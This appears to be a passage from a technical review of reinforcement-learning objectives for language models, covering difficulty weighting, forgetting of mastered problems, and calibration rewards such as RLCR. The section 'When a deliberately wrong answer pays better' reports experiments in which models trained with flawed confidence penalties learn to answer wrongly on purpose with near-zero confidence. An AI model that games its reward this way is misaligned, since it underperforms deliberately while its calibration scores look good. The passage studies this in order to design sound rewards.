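If more weight on hard problems helps, a developer might try a multiplier of 1/p² instead of 1/p. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) shows the effect on a single group of samples. Suppose one of 32 answers is correct. REINFORCE moves the model toward that answer with a strength of 1/32, MaxRL with a strength of 1, and an algorithm based on 1/p² with a strength of 16.5. If all 32 answers were correct, the strength would be 1 under all three. The 1/p² algorithm therefore makes its largest updates when it has only one correct answer to learn from, and that answer may be correct by luck or for a bad reason. Averaging over 32 correct answers would reduce the variance of this noise by a factor of 32.

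Zheng also argues that developers should compare objectives at the same overall step size, because a larger multiplier can look better just by making larger updates. At a fixed step size, putting more weight on one problem means putting less on others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily each problem's solve rate changes and on whether the developer cares about pass@1 or pass@k.

Decugis and colleagues at Meta tested the trade-off at a larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Meta's 32-billion-parameter CWM on competitive programming, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on software repair. They multiplied the weights of Dr. GRPO by (1 − p)^(α − 1) to vary which difficulty gets the most push. The total push is then p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at a solve rate of p = 1/(1 + α).

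On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the best pass@100 came from methods that pushed hardest at a solve rate between 0.25 and 0.4. F-GRPO's two usual settings also peak within this range, at 1/3 and 1/4. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Solve rate with the most push | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 15.2 | 52.2 |
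| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | 37.4 | 62.5 |
| Power weighting, α = 2 | 0.33 | 40.3 | 66.0 |
| Pass@8 training | 0.125 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| FADE | follows the average solve rate | 40.7 | 68.2 |

Pass@8 training, which targets the hardest problems, did worse than Dr. GRPO even on pass@100. But it also has less data to learn from, because it uses only groups in which exactly one of eight answers is correct and ignores incorrect answers.

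The function h(p) doesn't explain every difference between methods. REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO both maximize p and differ only in the baseline they subtract from each reward, yet REINFORCE reached only 29.4 on pass@1 and 55.8 on pass@100. In theory the baseline doesn't affect the average update, but Decugis and colleagues found that it affects training in practice, partly because of the Adam optimizer. Extra weight on correct answers made the model's outputs too uniform, while extra weight on incorrect ones spread probability over tokens the model had never sampled.

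Before training in the software-repair experiment, making ten times as many attempts reduced the share of unsolved tasks to roughly 41% of what it had been. After training with Dr. GRPO, the figure was about 46%, so extra attempts had become less useful. With α = 2, it stayed at 41%. Dr. GRPO still improved the results for one attempt, but it raised the solve rates of easier tasks faster than those of harder ones. Its push is strongest at a solve rate of 0.5, and most tasks were below that, so the easier ones were pushed more.

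They checked this explanation by measuring the spread of the tasks' log-odds. Under Dr. GRPO, the gaps between easy and hard tasks grew by a factor of 1.23 in a fitted model, close to the 1.19 predicted from the weights and starting solve rates alone. But a task's own weight cannot account for most of its improvement, because pass@1 rose about as much on tasks that were never in the training set (from 0.44 to 0.77) as on those that were (from 0.44 to 0.74). Training on one task evidently helps with others, and the weights may matter mainly because they determine which kinds of task dominate.

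The best focus also depends on the model. With α = 2, the 32-billion-parameter model did about as well on LiveCodeBench as it did with Dr. GRPO. Its pass@1 was lower on the AIME, a mathematics competition used to test whether skills learned from programming carried over. It scored 41.2 on the 2024 problems, compared with 58.4 for Dr. GRPO, and 27.4 on the 2025 problems, compared with 46.1. Its pass@100 on the 2025 problems was higher, at 84.6 against 80.0, but that is a difference of little more than one problem out of 30.

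Decugis and colleagues conclude that no fixed focus suits the whole of training. Early on, the model has most to learn from hard problems. Later, the problems still unsolved are often faulty or out of reach, and with a fixed focus on them, noise makes up more and more of each update. Their method, FADE, sets α to (1 − average solve rate)/(average solve rate), so the push is always strongest on problems whose solve rate matches the current average. At an average of 0.25, α is 3. At 0.5, α is 1 and the difficulty weighting is the same as under Dr. GRPO. FADE also increases the weight of incorrect answers when the model's outputs become too uniform.

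FADE had the best results on the newer version of LiveCodeBench for both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. On an older version, the fixed setting α = 2 roughly matched it for the smaller model, with 56.3 against 56.1 on pass@1 and 82.1 against 82.0 on pass@100. But the fixed setting took 50,000 training steps to reach its best results, while FADE took 30,000.

### Forgetting mastered problems

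All these methods give easy problems less weight, so the model may forget how to solve them. GRPO gives no weight to a problem when every answer in its group is correct, so nothing in the update preserves the model's ability to solve that problem while it learns from others.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out this risk in methods that favor medium difficulty in *DARO*. They group problems by solve rate and learn a weight w for each group by minimizing w × loss − log w. The minimum is at w = 1/loss, so every group contributes the same weighted loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DARO averaged 50.8 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.4 for GRPO. The gain was larger on GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, where accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. This is consistent with less forgetting, but Zhou and colleagues did not track individual problems. By their approximation, the loss also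 depends on how much correct and incorrect answers differ in length, so equal losses don't guarantee equal gradients.

Liao and colleagues tried to measure forgetting directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and called a problem mastered if all 16 sampled answers were correct. Mastered problems eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. One training step after the model mastered these problems, its accuracy on them was only about 95%.

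Some of this drop would occur without any forgetting. A problem with a true solve rate of 0.95 has a 44% chance of 16 correct answers in a row, so some problems counted as mastered were never fully mastered. If solve rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, problems with 16 correct answers would have an average solve rate of 17/18, or 94.4%, even before the update. In these experiments, most problems were either very easy or very hard, so the effect was probably smaller. Sampling another 16 answers from the model before the update would have separated forgetting from chance.

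Liao and colleagues developed MCPO, which penalizes the model when its answers to mastered problems change by more than a set amount in one update. It also gives more weight to problems the model solves more than half the time. They report gains in pass@1 and pass@k on three mathematics tests.

The penalty is compatible with F-GRPO because F-GRPO gets no gradient from mastered problems. MCPO's extra weight conflicts with F-GRPO, which reduces the weight of the same problems and also reports better pass@k. The two papers used different models and baselines, and MCPO combines its weighting with the penalty, so their results do not show whether raising or lowering the weight is better. FADE's schedule suggests that each could be right at different times, because it shifts focus toward easier problems as the average solve rate rises.

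## Which choices make models overconfident?

Logistic loss is a proper loss, yet many neural networks trained with it are overconfident. Language models trained on pass/fail results are often overconfident too, although their reward does not depend on confidence.

### Why confidence keeps growing

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 5-layer network with a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, higher confidence can still lower its loss.

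Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 3 points higher than the other class on every training example. Doubling all its scores lowers the average training loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. On new data, the network is right 90% of the time, and the class it chooses always leads by 3 points. Doubling the scores changes none of these decisions, but it raises the network's confidence from 95% to 99.8% and its average loss on new data from 0.35 to 0.60. That loss would be lowest with a lead of 2.2 points, where the network's confidence would match its 90% accuracy.

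This overconfidence is consistent with the theorem about proper losses. With one label per training input, every label looks certain, so predicting it with 100% probability minimizes the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also distinguishes a property of the objective from the result of training. Having one label per input also makes a reward model's scores grow, which inflates the gaps between them.

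Stopping training earlier can limit the growth of overconfidence, but it sometimes leaves the model less accurate. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping at the lowest log loss would have produced a classifier that made more errors.

Guo and colleagues also found that ECE rose with the network's depth and width. It was higher with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, and with less weight decay, an L2 penalty on the parameters. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the point of best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but the results for network size and weight decay fit the explanation, since larger networks can fit more of the training data and weight decay limits how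 large the scores grow.

Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number T chosen on held-out data. In the example with doubled scores, T = 2.7 brings the confidence back to 90%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

### Label smoothing, focal loss and squared loss

The shape of a penalty determines how fast confidence grows on an example the model has already learned. The table shows one example, whose score started at 0, after 100,000 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

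| Loss | Margin reached | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 9.2 | 99.99% |
| Brier, through a sigmoid | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Logistic with label smoothing of 10% | 2.2 | 90% |

When the margin m is large, the gradient weight shrinks as exp(−m) under logistic loss, exp(−2m) under the Brier score and exp(−3m) under focal loss. All three would eventually push confidence to 100%, though focal loss would take much longer. Only label smoothing limits the margin to a finite value, which keeps confidence below 100%.

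That limit is the same for every example, clear or ambiguous. A confidence of 90% is too low if the network is right 97% of the time on new data, and too high if it is right only 80% of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards. It also warns that an underconfident model can seem better calibrated on unfamiliar data. For example, a model with 90% confidence and 97% accuracy on clean images has a gap of 7 points. If blurring the images lowers its accuracy to 88% and its confidence stays at 90%, the gap shrinks to 2 points only because the model makes more mistakes.

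Inverse focal loss multiplies logistic loss by (1 + p)^γ, and researchers have also credited it with better calibration. Zhou and colleagues compared it with focal loss on ten combinations of image dataset and network. The table shows each loss's average ECE across the ten, in percentage points.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Focal | Inverse focal | Zhou and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4 networks) | 2.7 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
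| CIFAR-100 (4 networks) | 6.7 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (2 networks) | 3.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Range of best temperatures | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

A best temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident, and one below 1 means it was underconfident. Cross-entropy mostly left the networks overconfident, inverse focal loss made them slightly more so, and focal loss overcorrected, leaving them underconfident. Zhou and colleagues describe focal loss as overconfident in one set of results, but their fitted temperatures do not support that as a general description.

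The temperatures suggest why focal loss has a mixed record. It lowers confidence a lot, which helps on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy is badly overconfident, but hurts on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy is already close to calibrated. Inverse focal loss had a higher ECE than cross-entropy for all ten networks. Proponents of inverse focal loss argue that focal loss erases information about which examples are difficult, leaving less for a later correction such as temperature scaling to use. Zhou and colleagues' results offer little support for this. After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss had a lower per-class calibration error than focal loss for four of the ten networks, but it beat cross-entropy for only one, and by a tiny amount.

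Zhou and colleagues' own loss gives an example more weight the higher its confidence ranks among the others, up to a threshold, and weights all examples above the threshold equally. If the threshold is the median, an example at the 10th percentile has a weight of 0.21 and every example in the upper half has a weight of 1.39. This loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy for all ten networks, but accuracy fell for seven of them, by up to 2.1 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that the public code for another variant, dual focal loss, calibrates well but does the opposite of what its designers intended. Some published explanations of why a loss works may therefore not match the code that produced the results.

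The same network trained with squared loss on the score can look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the developer converts its score into a probability. A network that fits every training example exactly gives each a margin of 1. The linear conversion that recovers probabilities from this loss turns that margin into 100%, while a sigmoid turns it into 73%. Zhou and colleagues list squared loss among the objectives meant to improve calibration but did not test it. Hui and Belkin's large comparison of squared loss with cross-entropy measured accuracy and error rates.

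### Why pass/fail rewards favor guessing

Suppose a language model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students guessing on a hard exam when they are unsure, and argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

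When confidence is measured as the probability a model gives to an answer, a pass/fail reward pushes it toward 100%. In the earlier example, where one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the model earns the most reward by always giving the more likely answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident by this measure.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes how to remove the pressure toward overconfidence by subtracting the model's own probability for the chosen answer from the correctness reward. If the first of two answers is correct 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The second answer's average reward is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so training moves probability to the second. At a probability of 0.6, both average rewards are 0 and the probabilities don't change on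 average. The average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score. When the correct label is known, training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

Many reasoning models write their confidence as a number after the answer. A pass/fail reward ignores this number, so it gives the model no reason to prefer stating 30% or 100%. Stated confidence often rises anyway. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B to give an answer and a confidence but rewarded only the answer. Judging by the accuracy and calibration figures, the model's average confidence rose from about 95% to 99% on mathematics problems and from about 90% to 99% on reading questions.

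Models likely become overconfident in part because training reinforces everything in a successful output, including the stated confidence. If answers marked 100% confident are right half the time and answers marked 80% confident are right 40% of the time, training makes "100%" more common, even though it is far too high.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. If q is the stated confidence,

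reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. For the question that the model solves 30% of the time, an honest statement of 30% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The average reward is therefore 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. If the model claims 90%, the penalty rises to 0.57 and the reward falls to −0.27.

An honest model with solve rate p earns p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so answering more accurately also raises its reward.

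They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: ECE |
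|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, with a cross-entropy confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Pass/fail, with a Brier confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pass/fail training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model became more accurate. The model's final ECE and Brier score are both 0.37, the same as its error rate, which means it claimed almost complete confidence in nearly every answer, up from an average of about 93% before training. On the new tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the same rise in confidence made calibration worse.

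The two confidence classifiers are separate 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with the Brier score, to predict whether the pass/fail model's answers were correct. After training on HotpotQA, the cross-entropy classifier was better calibrated on new tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24 against 0.33. After training on mathematics, the Brier classifier was better calibrated on new tasks, with an ECE of 0.27 against 0.33. On the mathematics problems themselves, both had an ECE of 0.10. These results give no sign that either proper loss consistently produces better calibration.

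RLCR was less clearly ahead in mathematics. Its ECE was 0.10, the same as the classifiers' and lower than the pass/fail reward's 0.26. Its accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% for the pass/fail reward. A version first trained to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty reached an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% measured before any training.

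RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so Damani and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from the prompt. Adding the analysis to the pass/fail model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving it out of the RLCR model's answers raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with the new reward. However, the RLCR model had also practiced stating its confidence during training, while the pass/fail model had not.

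Training can only reinforce confidence levels that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a limit of RLCR and similar methods. If a model states only 95% or 100%, then on the question it solves 30% of the time, the average rewards are −0.33 for 95% and −0.40 for 100%, so training favors 95%. It cannot favor 30% until the model happens to state a confidence close to that. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

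### When a deliberately wrong answer pays better

The Brier penalty has an upper limit of 1, and this turns out to be essential. Suppose a developer replaces it with a log penalty, which is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. On the question that the model solves 30% of the time, an honest attempt now earns

0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

With this reward, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when the solve rate is above about 65%, so below that rate the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

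Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that higher confidence never lowers f or raises g, that an honest confidence maximizes the average reward, and that a model with a higher solve rate never earns less. A smooth reward meets all three requirements if and only if

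- f rises at a rate of w(c) × (1 − c) and g falls at a rate of w(c) × c, for some weight w(c) that is never negative, and
- at a confidence of zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the reward proper, and w(c) is the same kind of threshold weight that distinguishes logistic loss from the Brier score. The second removes any incentive to fail deliberately. For an honest model, the average reward changes with the solve rate at a rate of f(c) − g(c). This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so if it is nonnegative there, it is nonnegative at every confidence level.

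RLCR only just meets the condition that a correct answer earn at least as much as a wrong one, because both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks this condition, and an honest attempt then earns more than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence only when the solve rate is above 50%. With the Brier penalty alone and no reward for correctness, the deliberately wrong answer does at least as well as an honest attempt on every question.

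Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on three small models. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Reduced HotpotQA" is their version with two paragraphs removed at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are collections of math problems.

| Model and data | Correctness only | RLCR | Double Brier penalty | Log penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | 67.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
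| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath | 42.4 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, reduced HotpotQA | 42.0 | 41.7 | 28.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reduced HotpotQA | 43.7 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 33.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, DeepMath | 45.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, reduced HotpotQA | 39.8 | 41.9 | 29.8 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

The Brier penalty alone reduced accuracy to 1% or less in every case. Under this reward, Qwen 2.5 almost always gave a wrong answer with almost no confidence, so its ECE was about 0.005 on all four data sets. Choosing a model by calibration alone would have meant choosing the worst one in the study.

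The results for the double Brier penalty and the log penalty were much less uniform. Both made Qwen 2.5 give up on DeepMath completely but had little effect on HotpotQA. The log penalty did no harm to Gemma, although its higher break-even point should make it more dangerous than the double Brier penalty. The log penalty's 78.7% with Qwen 3 on DeepMath is hard to interpret because many outputs in those runs had formatting errors, which also lowered some of the other figures. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models learn to fail deliberately.

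Where it happened only partly, accuracy fell most on hard questions. With the double Brier penalty on reduced HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on questions with both relevant paragraphs and from 21.0% to 9.6% on questions with neither. This is another way a training objective can make a model neglect difficult cases, and average accuracy could hide the effect if most questions were easy.

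A log penalty can be safe if the developer makes it small enough and limits how low the confidence can go. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.19, which makes it small enough for any confidence above about 0.5%. Qwen 2.5's accuracy then stayed close to its level under the correctness-only reward on all four data sets used to test it.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

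Under any reward that meets both conditions, a model earns the highest average reward by stating its true solve rate, but the penalties for overstating and understating it can differ. Suppose the true solve rate is 70%. Under RLCR, stating 90% and stating 50% both lower the average reward by 0.04. Other choices of w(c) make one error lower the reward more than the other.

Tan and colleagues tested several such rewards. One, a hybrid of the Brier and log penalties, gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its weight w(c) is 1/(1 − c), so it penalizes overconfidence most heavily when confidence is near 100%. Another, here called the lenient reward, has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + 4c), which is largest at low confidence.

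| Reward | w at 0.1 and 0.9 | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 2.8, 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 2, 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid | 1.1, 10 | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The next table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen 3, reduced HotpotQA |
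|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.7 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Lenient | 3.8 | 13.2 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 2.4 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.5 | 10.8 | 17.7 |

The order is mostly as the theory predicts, but the three proper rewards differ much less from one another than they do from the correctness-only reward. With unlimited training and a flexible enough model, all three would produce the same calibrated confidence, so the choice of shape matters only to the extent that training falls short of that. The choice of shape can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 26.4% accuracy with the hybrid, compared with 40.6% with RLCR.

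The same mathematics connects these rewards to exam scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues proposed a test in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold set by the examiner. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering would then lose 0.6 points on average for someone with a 60% chance of being right and gain 0.2 for someone with an 80% chance. Answering is better than abstaining only when that chance is above 75%. Tan and colleagues proved that, apart from constants, every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted mixture of such tests over all thresholds. RLCR is the mixture in which threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t).

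### Causes outside the loss

The effect of a loss is clearest when the model, data and prompt stay the same. When Tan and colleagues switched Qwen 2.5 from the correctness-only reward to RLCR on reduced HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.55 to 0.06 and its accuracy hardly changed. The reward therefore accounts for most of the overconfidence in that setting. The evidence for blaming the loss is weaker for ordinary classifiers. Guo and colleagues found large differences in calibration between networks of different sizes, and logistic loss produces overconfidence mainly when the network can fit all its labels.

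Some overconfidence remained even with proper rewards, and the data may explain part of it. On HotpotQA, every reward that met both of Tan and colleagues' conditions left Qwen 2.5 overconfident by at least 10 points. The training set mixed easy, medium and hard questions, but the test set had only hard ones. A model that had learned its success rate in training would be overconfident on this harder test.

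Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. On BigMath, the RLCR model's overall ECE was 0.02, but its average confidence was 9 points below its accuracy on the easiest third of the problems and 19 points above it on the hardest third. A single temperature cannot correct both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that developers can fit separate temperatures for different kinds of input, but this takes more held-out data and risks overfitting.

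Most methods calibrate models less well on unfamiliar data. A model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on its training task and 0.21 on new tasks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Even after temperature scaling had corrected each model's general over- or underconfidence, every model's calibration error grew as the researchers corrupted the images more severely.

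Missing knowledge is a separate problem. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses the Good-Turing estimate of how much a training sample leaves out. The chance that a new example is absent from the sample is roughly the share of training examples that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, about 20% of birthdays drawn from the same source will be missing from that text. Changing the loss can't supply these facts, but it can affect whether the model guesses or abstains when asked for them.

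A model can make false statements without being overconfident. If it correctly assigns a 10% probability to each of ten dates, it is perfectly calibrated, but it will still be wrong 90% of the time when it has to name one.

Evaluation affects overconfidence because developers use it to choose which models to release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy tests encourage unwarranted guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses and scores about 70, while the other abstains and scores 60. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about 40 and the other model would still score 60.
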